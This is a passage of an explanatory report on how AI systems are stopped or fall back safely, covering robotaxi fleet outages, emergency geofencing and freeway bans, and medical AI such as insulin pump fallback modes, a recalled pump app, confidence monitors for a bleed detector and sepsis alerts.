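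Doubling the deceleration to 8 m/s² would shorten the stopping distance by about 53 metres, which is less than the vehicle travels during the remote employee's two-second delay. At motorway speeds, triggering the stop quickly therefore helps more than braking hard, and it is also easier on the driver behind. The 30-second rule does not help with emergency braking on a freeway. It makes more sense for a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, where half a minute is tolerable and the alternative may be a long wait.

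### Why a rarely used stop needs testing

If a car's ordinary brakes fail, the fault shows up at the next traffic light. A hard emergency stop might go unused for years, so a broken part in it can go unnoticed until someone needs the stop.

Engineers express this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a stop won't work at the moment when something triggers it. Suppose its parts fail at a constant rate and only a test reveals the failure. The probability of a failure between two tests is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the test interval. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for half of it. This gives:

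average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose a stop mechanism has a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in about 11 years of continuous service. If it is tested monthly (about every 730 hours), the probability that it will fail when needed is about 0.0036, or one in 274. With the same parts but yearly tests, the probability is 0.044, or one in 23. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, about 11 would have a broken stop at any time with monthly tests, and about 131 with yearly tests.

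Robotaxis regularly return to a depot to charge, so a company could test much of the mechanism every day. Daily tests would lower the probability to 0.00012, or on average less than one car in the fleet of 3,000.

These figures assume that each test finds every failure and that mechanics repair it immediately. If monthly tests miss one failure in ten, and only a thorough yearly inspection finds those, the probability rises from 0.0036 to about 0.0077. A test that confirms that a stop command arrives but never applies the brakes could easily miss that many. Everyday use also tests the network connection only in part. Remote staff answer cars' questions over it all day, so they would soon notice if it failed, but this doesn't show that a car would obey a termination command that nobody has ever sent.

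The formula also covers only random part failures. The error in the Munich team's state machine was a design fault, present whenever that version of the code ran, and no failure rate for sensors or brakes would have included it. To find such faults, engineers have to cause failures deliberately, for instance by shutting down the positioning software on a closed track and timing the brakes. They have to repeat the test after software updates, because an update can break a stop mechanism that worked before.

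The people who carry out a stop need testing too. Kröger and Brettin expect remote operators to make more errors when a sudden demand follows a long period with little to do, and few police officers will have practised the override on every company's cars. The 30-second response is easier to check, because a fire department can call the company's number at night and time the answer.

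## Stopping a fleet, or the vehicles in one area

Drivers can usually get round a single stopped robotaxi or take the next street. When a hundred stop at once, the next street may be blocked too. If one junction in twenty has a stalled car and a fire engine has to cross twenty junctions to reach a fire, the chance that all twenty are clear is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With a stalled car at one junction in a hundred, the chance would be about 82%. These figures are rough, because stalled cars cluster on busy roads and a fire engine can often squeeze past.

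The stopped cars also delay the recovery crews who could clear them, because the crews have to drive through the same traffic. Robotaxis that still work get stuck behind those that don't and may then send requests for help too. Trams are especially likely to be blocked because they can't steer around obstacles. When San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion in early 2026, it raised the concern that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff rejected the objection as outside their remit because the DMV is responsible for road safety. Staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and they approved its passenger safety plan in August.

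### The San Francisco power cut

San Diego's example was the outage of 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction until somebody answered. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced this check as a precaution in its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, most of them without trouble.

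Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the state's regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling cars to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park the remaining cars or bring them in.

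Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. The count includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by dark traffic signals. A city hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as vehicles.

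The effect on emergency services is less in doubt. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative conceded in January that there had been a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders. According to SFCTA's summary of the March hearing, there were at least three. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and first responders did so in at least two cases. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

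Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account mostly supports him. Uncertain cars stopped and sent requests for help, as designed, but too many requests arrived at once for the staff to keep up. Waymo also suspended the service 55 minutes after the requests surged, and could have done so sooner.

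Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer questions. Marking a region is probably the more useful change, because one staff decision can replace many nearly identical answers.

### The Wuhan outage

A large group of robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped at nearly the same time on the evening of 31 March 2026, whereas the cars in San Francisco stalled at different times over an afternoon and evening. The Wuhan cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported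 that, according to a traffic officer, the failure had affected at least 100 vehicles.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app continued to show the trip as active, nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after about half an hour an automated voice said the cause was a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, so it could apparently still drive. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

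Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One pressed it several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another was told on screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited ten, then got through with the SOS button and left the car. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped robotaxis.

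Police attributed the outage only to a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's back-end system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost connection triggered a rule to stop in place. This fits the "network issue" message, but the commentary names no source. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A lost connection is therefore the most likely explanation, but no official source has confirmed it.

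On 1 April, Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan. Later that month, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide. Three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and called for self-reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilots or expand into more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The freeze limited how many cars a similar fault could affect, but it did not itself take licensed cars off the road or fix the fault in them.

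The industry-wide review ended in late June, and authorities gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Residents began seeing Apollo Go cars, some with safety drivers, on Wuhan's streets again in early July. By early August, passengers could order rides in three districts away from the busy centre, although FintecDaily reports long waits in one of them.

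### A queue for recovery

Suppose 100 cars have stopped, ten remote staff are on duty, and each car needs five minutes of one person's time:

time until the last car moves = cars ÷ staff × minutes per car = 100 ÷ 10 × 5 = 50 minutes

The average car gets moving after about 28 minutes. Doubling the staff would halve both times. Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents in February 2026. At the same pace, those agents would take more than three and a half hours to clear a stop that affected every car.

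The calculation assumes that no more cars stop in the meantime. Ten people who need five minutes per car can help 120 cars an hour. If 150 cars an hour need help, the backlog grows by 30 every hour, and faster if the stopped cars hold up others that then need help. Suspending new trips early can therefore be more useful than calling in extra staff later.

It also assumes that staff can solve every problem remotely. In San Francisco, about 4% of the stops ended with somebody retrieving the car. If four of the 100 cars need this, and two crews each take 45 minutes per car, the last one moves after an hour and a half, even if the crews leave immediately. They probably won't, because staff may first try to fix the problem remotely.

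The order in which staff help the cars also matters. If they follow the order of requests, a car blocking a fire station may wait 50 minutes behind cars in quiet side streets. Helping it first gets it moving in five minutes and delays each car that asked earlier by at most five. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a system for triaging operational problems. To triage well, the company also needs the city to tell it which streets the emergency services need. On the night of the power cut, the surge in requests also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline, and one reply to city services took almost an hour.

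### The lost-connection dilemma

When a robotaxi loses contact with its company, it can't determine whether its modem has failed, a tunnel is blocking the signal, the mobile network is down or the company's servers have crashed. So it has to follow the same rule in each case, at least at first.

If a car must halt when it loses its connection, it can't drive for long without anyone able to help or stop it. But a network or server fault then stops every affected car, as probably happened in Wuhan, while staff can't reach the cars to move them.

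If the rule is that cars keep driving when they lose their network connection, a network fault does not cause them to block the road. But until the connection returns, the company cannot order them to leave a fire zone or to stop after it discovers a software fault.

The same event can cut a vehicle's connection and create the need for a remote stop. An earthquake can bring down mobile masts and also give the city a reason to clear the streets, and the San Francisco power cut disabled traffic signals and mobile service together. A company therefore can't estimate the risk of both happening at once by multiplying the two probabilities. The best argument for driving on after losing a connection is that connections fail often but remote stops are rarely needed, so the two should seldom coincide. That would be convincing if they were independent.

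To limit how long an unreachable car keeps driving, the company could send each car permission to drive that lasts ten minutes, and renew it every minute. A tunnel or a short network fault would then not stop the car. If the renewals stop, the car begins to park nine to ten minutes later, after travelling about three miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. A shorter limit stops unreachable cars sooner but makes brief faults more disruptive. Ten minutes might be sensible for a car that is driving normally, but it is far too long for one heading into roadworks, and that car needs an on-board stop whatever the limit.

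The company also has to decide what the car does when its permission runs out. Zhu thinks a disconnected car should ideally pull over to the roadside rather than stop in a traffic lane. To do so, it needs an onboard map of suitable places and driving software that works without remote help. According to the July commentary on Wuhan, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed on 16 June 2026, would require an automated driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance by itself. Pulling over works less well in a large outage, because hundreds of cars may look for parking on the same streets at once. The company could reduce this competition by assigning each car a parking place in advance.

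A second connection, such as a modem on another mobile network, helps too. Both connections lead to the company's own servers, so the company also needs a backup system in a separate data centre in case those servers fail. Finally, a car can store instructions, such as a ban on freeways, and keep following them after it loses its connection.

### Halts, drains and bans

A company that can still communicate with its cars can order an immediate halt or a drain, in which each car finishes its current trip, takes no new one, and then parks or returns to a depot. It can also ban its cars from an area or a type of road.

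| Order | What a car with a passenger does | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Stops at once, or at the nearest place it can safely reach | The software is dangerous on any road | Cars block streets and each other |
| Drain | Completes the trip, then parks or returns to a depot | Continuing for a while is safe, as before a storm | A faulty car keeps driving until its trip ends |
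| Area ban | Leaves the area or takes a route around it | A fire, a crime scene or a flood | The way out may be blocked |
| Road-type ban | Leaves at the next exit and uses other roads | The fault causes danger mainly on that type of road | The fault may also matter elsewhere |

A drain, which lets cars finish their trips, is less disruptive than an immediate stop but takes longer. If every trip lasts 20 minutes and the cars are at random points in their trips, half of the occupied cars are free after 10 minutes and the last after 20. Traffic jams make this longer. Waymo's response in San Francisco was close to a drain. The company told Fortune that most active trips finished before the cars pulled over or returned to depots. Waymo recalled the cars in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A drain also needs somewhere for the cars to go, which is difficult when the depots have lost power.

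An immediate halt is justified when the next few minutes of driving are more dangerous than hundreds of stopped cars. That could be true if an update disabled pedestrian detection, but it would rarely be true of a fault that shows up only at roadworks. Companies can also combine the orders, for example by halting empty cars at the kerb while occupied ones finish their trips.

Bans on an area or a road type work mainly through route planning. The car treats the forbidden roads as closed and looks for a route that avoids them. This only works if the map is right about where the car is and what kind of road it is on, but the car doesn't need to recognise the danger that led to the ban. For example, a ban can keep a robotaxi off freeways even if it can't recognise a closed freeway lane.

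### Emergency geofencing in California

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a computer system uses to control where vehicles may go. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has let emergency officials, including dispatchers, police officers and first responders, send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The message identifies the location by an address, a junction, coordinates or another customary method. It must also give an initial duration, which the official can extend if necessary.

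The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet". The statute doesn't require the cars to have left by then, though many reports say it does. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) is easy to misread this way because it describes a duty to direct fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes".

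The California DMV agreed with commenters that its draft definition of an "avoidance area" went beyond the statute, and it changed its rules to match, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final definition requires the manufacturer to issue the direction. Cars already inside the area still have to leave, but there is no time limit. If a company violates the rules, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit, according to the agency's announcement.

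A car half a mile inside the boundary, averaging 15 miles an hour, needs two minutes to drive out. If the company uses its full two minutes to send the order, the car leaves four minutes after the official's message. In heavy traffic it may take much longer, and a car without a connection won't receive the order. A strict deadline for leaving might send a car down the road that the fire engines are using. A better record of compliance would include when each car received the order and when it left, so that a fire department could see where the delay arose.

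The statute doesn't set the size of the area around an address or junction. "Leave 500 Main Street" could mean one building or several blocks, so officials and companies have to agree on the meaning in advance. A city also may not be able to start sending these messages on the day of a disaster, because a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to send them. The city has to repeat this process with each robotaxi operator.

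Geofencing can keep cars away from an incident but is less useful for cars that have already stalled there. For those cars, the same law requires a remote operator who can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. During the San Francisco power cut, a geofence sent at 4 p.m. might have kept many cars out of the area without power, but one sent at 6 p.m. would have required cars to leave junctions where some were already waiting for a response.

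### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide after the construction-zone incidents of May 2026. In June it recalled its fifth-generation cars because they could enter closed lanes at highway speed. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) puts the recall at nearly 3,800 vehicles, while Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, gives 3,871. According to Potter, the company's recall report described more than a dozen cases in which cars entered closed freeway work zones.

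Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the cars began returning to freeways on about 29 July. The first areas were Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) describes an update that improved how the cars recognise a scene and choose a route.

The update didn't solve the problem. The incidents on Highway 101 and Interstate 280 happened on 5 and 6 November, a little over three months later. The DMV's ban of 11 November became public on 17 November. It covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and deployment, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't avoid the ban by running the same driverless cars without passengers, but it can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

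Waymo itself then paused freeway operations nationwide, in all five markets where it drove on freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The DMV had authority over only two of them, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

A ban by road type suited this fault better than the other orders. An immediate halt would have left cars standing on freeways, and draining the whole fleet would have ended street rides too. A geofence around each construction site would have needed an accurate, current list of closures. The ban made passengers' trips longer, and it did not establish whether the same software could also misread roadworks on city streets, where mistakes happen at lower speed. Waymo's second recall, on 20 November, also covered junctions where a person directs traffic, which suggests that some of the software's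 problems weren't confined to freeways.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has given no timeline, according to Potter. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* on 18 November that the company was working with officials on a return, but there had been no further news of a return by 5 December.

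### Checking who sent a fleet command

A forged stop command could endanger a car's passengers or, if sent to a whole fleet, block a city. Cars therefore have to check where a command comes from. The company uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each command, and the car uses a matching public key to confirm that the command is genuine and unaltered. The command also needs a timestamp or serial number, so that the car can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again.

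A stop order sent by mistake or with a stolen key can still carry a valid signature. A company can limit the damage by giving each key authority over only one city and requiring two people to approve any stop above a certain size. These checks take time, and each can fail. For example, a car might reject a genuine stop order because a certificate expired overnight. It is therefore reasonable to let one employee pull over a single car quickly and to require the second approval for larger orders, such as one covering a thousand cars.

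Rules programmed into each car are another safeguard. For instance, a car that receives a remote order to stop while on a railway crossing could drive to the far side before stopping. This helps whether the order came from an attacker or from an employee who selected the wrong group of cars.

Emergency geofencing is harder to protect because the messages come from many police and fire departments outside the company. California's statute allows "commonly available communication methods" and doesn't specify how a company should verify the sender. Companies could issue passwords or verified contact details during the exchange of information that precedes an official's first message. The checks can be fairly light for a geofence that diverts robotaxis around a few blocks for half an hour, because a false one would do limited harm. A geofence that covers a whole city warrants a call back to the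 dispatcher.

Ordinary ride requests can also bring many robotaxis to one place. Fortune reported in August 2026 that a San Francisco prankster had gotten 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. A limit on how many cars the company sends to one block could prevent this, but checking who sent a fleet command would not.

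## Stopping an AI system for one patient

The effect of stopping an AI system for one patient depends on what the system does. When a closed-loop device stops, someone or something else has to take over the treatment. When decision support stops, the clinician has to work without its predictions or alerts. Stopping a tool that writes to the patient's record, such as one that drafts visit notes from recorded conversations, prevents new text but doesn't remove what is already there.

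*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns against using such terms interchangeably, because one system may contain several of these components. A sepsis tool may calculate a score, show an alert and file the score in the chart. If a nurse turns off only the alert, the tool keeps filing scores in the chart.

### Fallback modes in closed-loop devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance on closed-loop devices, which include ventilators that adjust oxygen, anaesthesia machines and automated insulin pumps. It defines a fallback mode, following the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, as the mode or state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault".

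Stopping the system ends automatic control, but treatment may well continue. In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects from a device that delivers a drug. The device notifies the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, without adjusting it to the patient's response.

Whether it is safer to stop or continue depends on the drug. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a supervising program that reads a patient's blood oxygen and tells a pump to stop giving pain medicine if the readings suggest an overdose. Stopping is the right response to too much pain medicine, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

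The preset rate can also be wrong for the patient's current condition. Suppose a ventilator starts a patient on 30% oxygen and gradually raises it to 80% to keep blood oxygen steady as the lungs get worse. If the sensor fails and the ventilator returns to 30%, the patient is in immediate danger. The staff may not expect this, because the steady reading never set off an alarm. The FDA warns that automatic control can hide a patient's deterioration. It recommends showing users how much treatment the device has been giving, the patient's vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to resolve the problem.

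Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider how quickly a user can react and whether the user still has the necessary skills. People who leave dosing to a machine for years may forget how to do it themselves. Manufacturers should therefore test whether users can do the tasks that a fallback mode requires.

None of this is binding, and the guidance gives few specifics on machine learning. The standard it relies on, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), does apply to controllers built with neural networks. It notes that classical software validation methods may not ensure acceptable risk in every clinical condition. This is a good reason to have a fallback mode that works without the algorithm.

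### How an insulin pump falls back

An automated insulin pump delivers a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses called boluses for meals or high glucose. The MiniMed 780G has an intermediate mode between automatic and manual dosing. If its glucose sensor stops sending readings, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. In automatic mode, the algorithm adjusts the basal dose every five minutes from recent glucose readings. It can also give correction boluses.
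2. When the readings stop, the pump switches to "Safe Basal", a constant rate that the algorithm sets from past insulin delivery. Automatic corrections stop.
3. If the pump and sensor are still not communicating after 30 minutes, a lost-signal alert appears, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard™ Checklist*.
4. The wearer can prick a finger, measure the glucose and enter the result, which prevents the pump from leaving automatic mode.
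5. Without that entry, the pump changes to manual mode when the time runs out. It then delivers the basal rates programmed by the wearer or a clinician, and the wearer decides on any other doses.

MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* gives a four-hour limit for dosing based on past delivery. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes an older version with a 90-minute limit. If the sensor failed at 11 p.m., the older pump would switch to manual mode at 12.30 a.m. and the newer one at about 3 a.m. The longer limit gives the wearer more time to respond, but the pump doses without current readings until it switches.

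The older version also entered Safe Basal when the algorithm had been giving its minimum dose for two and a half hours or its maximum dose for four hours. This rule can catch a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings.

These alerts usually go to the wearer, who may be asleep. An unresolved alarm on the 780G becomes a loud siren after ten minutes. Relatives can follow some pumps through a phone app, but they have to notice the problem and be able to help.

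Other pumps handle the loss of a sensor differently, as a comparison of five systems by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026) explains.

| System | What it does without sensor readings | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Constant rate from the algorithm, then manual mode | After a finger-prick reading, if it has left automatic mode |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed rates after 20 minutes | Automatically, with the readings |
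| Omnipod 5 | Constant rate from the algorithm after 20 minutes; never changes to manual mode by itself | Automatically, with the readings |
| twiist | Programmed rates within 30 minutes, once readings have been missing for more than 15 | Automatically, with the readings |
| iLet | Automatic doses based on finger-prick readings for up to 72 hours, then no insulin | When the sensor reconnects |

The iLet has no manual mode and doesn't let its wearer give a bolus directly. This spares the wearer from managing settings, but after three days without a sensor the iLet has no programmed rate to fall back on. ADCES advises having a backup insulin plan. The iLet displays its past daily doses, which can help in working out injection doses.

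When any pump stops completely, the wearer has only hours to find another source of insulin. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, so little remains in the body once delivery ends. Glucose then rises, and the blood can become dangerously acidic (diabetic ketoacidosis). The wearer needs to have a pen or syringe on hand and know the dose.

Restarting automatic insulin dosing also carries risk. Suppose a wearer injects six units of insulin by syringe while the pump is off, and its effect declines evenly to zero over four hours. Two hours later, three units are still active. If the pump restarts with no record of the injection, it may give more insulin for high glucose and push the level too low. The FDA therefore recommends that a device prompt the user for information about any treatment given during the interruption before it resumes automatic control.

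### The recall of Tandem's phone app

In 2024 a fault in a phone app stopped some people's insulin pumps altogether. The app, t:connect for the iPhone, displays data from Tandem's t:slim X2 pump and gives limited control over it. Version 2.7 came out on 12 February. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the failure went through these steps:

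1. The app crashed, and the phone's operating system restarted it.
2. The cycle repeated intermittently and caused excessive Bluetooth communication with the pump.
3. This drained the pump's battery faster than usual.
4. The pump shut down and insulin delivery stopped.

Tandem had received 224 injury reports and no reports of deaths by 15 April 2024. The recall covered 85,863 devices, or about 383 for each reported injury. That is not a reliable injury rate, since some users may not have reported an injury and a report doesn't prove that the app caused it. When Tandem wrote to customers on 26 March, it knew of one injury that had needed medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. The letter probably prompted some of the later reports.

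The pump's fallback to programmed rates didn't help, because automatic and manual dosing use the same battery. The sensor and the dosing algorithm could both work perfectly until the pump lost power, so a test that only disconnected the sensor would not have found this fault.

The component to stop was the app, because switching off the pump would have caused the interruption in insulin that the recall was meant to prevent. The instructions in the FDA notice were to keep using the pump, update the app, charge the battery before going to sleep and carry backup supplies. A wearer could probably also have ended the battery drain by deleting the app. That might be harder now because, according to ADCES, t:slim users with one of the compatible sensors have to connect it to the pump through the phone app.

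Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) announced on 12 August that some customers' batteries were still running down quickly after the first update, version 2.7.1. It released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version came out. The section on model versions covers how a company finds and replaces every copy of a faulty version.

### Withholding one prediction

A decision-support tool can be reliable for most patients but wrong about a particular one. Stopping it for everybody would also remove its useful predictions. The tool can instead abstain, giving no answer when an error is likely, or at least mark the answer as doubtful.

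*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The monitor, called the Ensemble Monitoring Model, consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained on a public set of 18,370 scans. Each network classifies the scan as "bleed" or "no bleed". The proportion that agrees with the detector, from none to all five, indicates how much confidence the radiologist should have in the detector's result. A hospital can use the monitor without access to the detector's code or weights, which commercial vendors rarely provide.

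The team tested it on 2,919 scans with a commercial detector that the FDA had cleared for sale.

| Monitoring networks | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the detector | 1,479 scans | 138 scans |
| At least one disagreed | 848 scans | 454 scans |

The detector was wrong in about 9% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the others, so disagreement is a useful warning. But 138 of the detector's errors, or 23%, occurred with full agreement. The published counts imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds. Many of these bleeds were probably very faint, since Fang and colleagues found that unanimous errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeds. Full agreement could make a radiologist less careful with these scans.

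Flagging every disagreement would send 45% of the scans for closer review, so the team set stricter thresholds. A "bleed" answer gets a low-confidence flag if two or fewer networks agree with it, and a "no bleed" answer gets one only if none agree. When an answer is flagged, the radiologist disregards it and reads the scan in the usual way.

The benefit depends on how common bleeds are. Where 15% of scans show one, reviewing flagged "bleed" answers improved accuracy by 11% relative to the detector alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. For "no bleed" answers, the gain was 1.4% and the false-alarm rate was 1.3%. Where only 5% of scans show a bleed, the false-alarm rate for "no bleed" answers exceeded the gain. These comparisons weight an unnecessary review and a corrected error equally, although a missed bleed can be fatal and a second look takes minutes. They also assume that radiologists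 always correct the detector's error on review, so the real gains would be smaller.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because of gaps in the training data. A single threshold could therefore protect some patients better than others.

The Ensemble Monitoring Model adds a flag but leaves the detector's answer visible. Hiding a doubtful answer would keep it from influencing the radiologist, but the hospital would then have to decide how soon to read the scan. Some detectors move suspected bleeds to the top of the reading list. If the software withholds an answer and leaves the scan at the bottom, the patient may wait longer because the AI was uncertain. A safer rule would be to read the scan early whenever the answer is withheld.

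### Silencing alerts for one patient

The Epic sepsis model scores patients every 15 minutes, so a dismissed alert can return with the next score. A patient whose score stays above the threshold could in principle trigger 24 alerts in six hours. A snooze would prevent the repeats, but it should end early if the patient's score rises sharply, because the doctor who dismissed the alert hadn't seen the new data.

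Silencing a tool for one patient makes sense when its advice no longer fits the patient's goals of care. For example, a dying patient who has chosen comfort care may not want the tests and antibiotics that a sepsis alert would prompt. The clinician needs a setting that turns off the sepsis alert for that patient but leaves other alerts on, such as drug allergy warnings.

The setting has to follow the patient. If the software ties it to a bed, the patient's alerts will come back on after a move to another ward, and the next patient in that bed will have theirs silenced. The setting should also expire, perhaps at discharge, so that alerts are on again if the patient returns months later with a new illness. Until then, every nurse and doctor on the case should be able to see that the alerts are off, who turned them off and why.

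Stops for individual patients can also be evidence of a problem with the tool itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends tracking how often alerts appear and how often clinicians override them. If doctors silence the same alert for most of their patients, the hospital should consider changing it for everybody, which requires a control that applies to all patients.

### What a stop leaves in the record

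Suppose a sepsis model uses another patient's laboratory result by mistake. At 2 p.m. it records a high score, and at 2.05 a doctor sees the alert. She orders antibiotics at 2.10, and a nurse gives the first dose at 2.30. At 3 p.m. the doctor signs a note, drafted by a different AI tool, that describes the patient as having probable sepsis. The hospital discovers the mix-up at 3.15 and turns off the model for this patient.

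| What is left | Its state after the stop | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Still in the chart, where other software may use it | Mark it as invalid and recalculate anything that used it |
| The antibiotic order | Still active, with more doses due | Review it, then continue or cancel it |
| The first dose | In the patient's body | Watch for side effects |
| The signed note | Part of the medical record | Add a correction that readers see with the original |
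| Copies of the note | In a referral letter or at another hospital | Send the correction to everyone who received it |

A clinician has to review each order that followed a bad prediction before deciding whether to cancel it. For example, a doctor who ordered antibiotics may have examined the patient and found other signs of infection, and stopping the drugs could then do more harm than the original error. The record can only help the clinician find the orders.

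Deleting the score and the note would also leave the next doctor with no explanation for the antibiotics and prevent investigators from reconstructing what happened. It is better to keep the original text and mark it clearly as wrong.

To trace the effects of the error, the record needs to hold:

- the patient's identity, the tool and its model version
- the input data, with the time and source of each value
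- the output, the alert threshold and any flag for low confidence
- who saw the output, when they saw it and what they did next
- links from the output to any resulting orders and notes
- the AI's draft as well as the signed text, so that a reviewer can see what the clinician changed
- where copies went, and when somebody stopped the tool

The FDA recommends a similar log for closed-loop devices. It should record mode changes, treatment adjustments, clinicians' interventions and anything a user enters, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure.

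The links between an alert and an order are the hardest to get right. If the doctor clicks "order antibiotics" inside the alert, software can record the connection, but if she closes the alert and places the order from another screen five minutes later, the record shows only that one followed the other. A search for affected orders therefore has to include those placed soon after the alert, some of which will be unrelated to it.

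Text is harder to trace than scores. A model's mistaken "probable sepsis" may pass from the signed note into a discharge summary, and a year later into another AI tool's summary. The mistake can still influence treatment then, although the original model may no longer be in use.

### When a patient refuses AI

A patient who says "no AI" may be objecting to a recording of the conversation, to software analysing their data, or only to a decision that no doctor has checked. Staff need to ask which, because the hospital may be able to honour one of these requests but not the others.

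A tool that drafts notes is usually the easiest to leave out. The doctor types the note instead of starting the recording. If the patient objects halfway through, the doctor can stop the recording, but the hospital still has to deal with the audio and any draft that already exists.

Whether a patient can turn off an insulin pump's automation and keep using the pump depends on its design. The MiniMed 780G has a manual mode, but the iLet doesn't, so an iLet wearer who refuses automation has to switch to another pump or to injections. An unconscious patient on an automated ventilator can't make the choice, so staff have to rely on the patient's earlier wishes or on whoever is allowed to decide for the patient.

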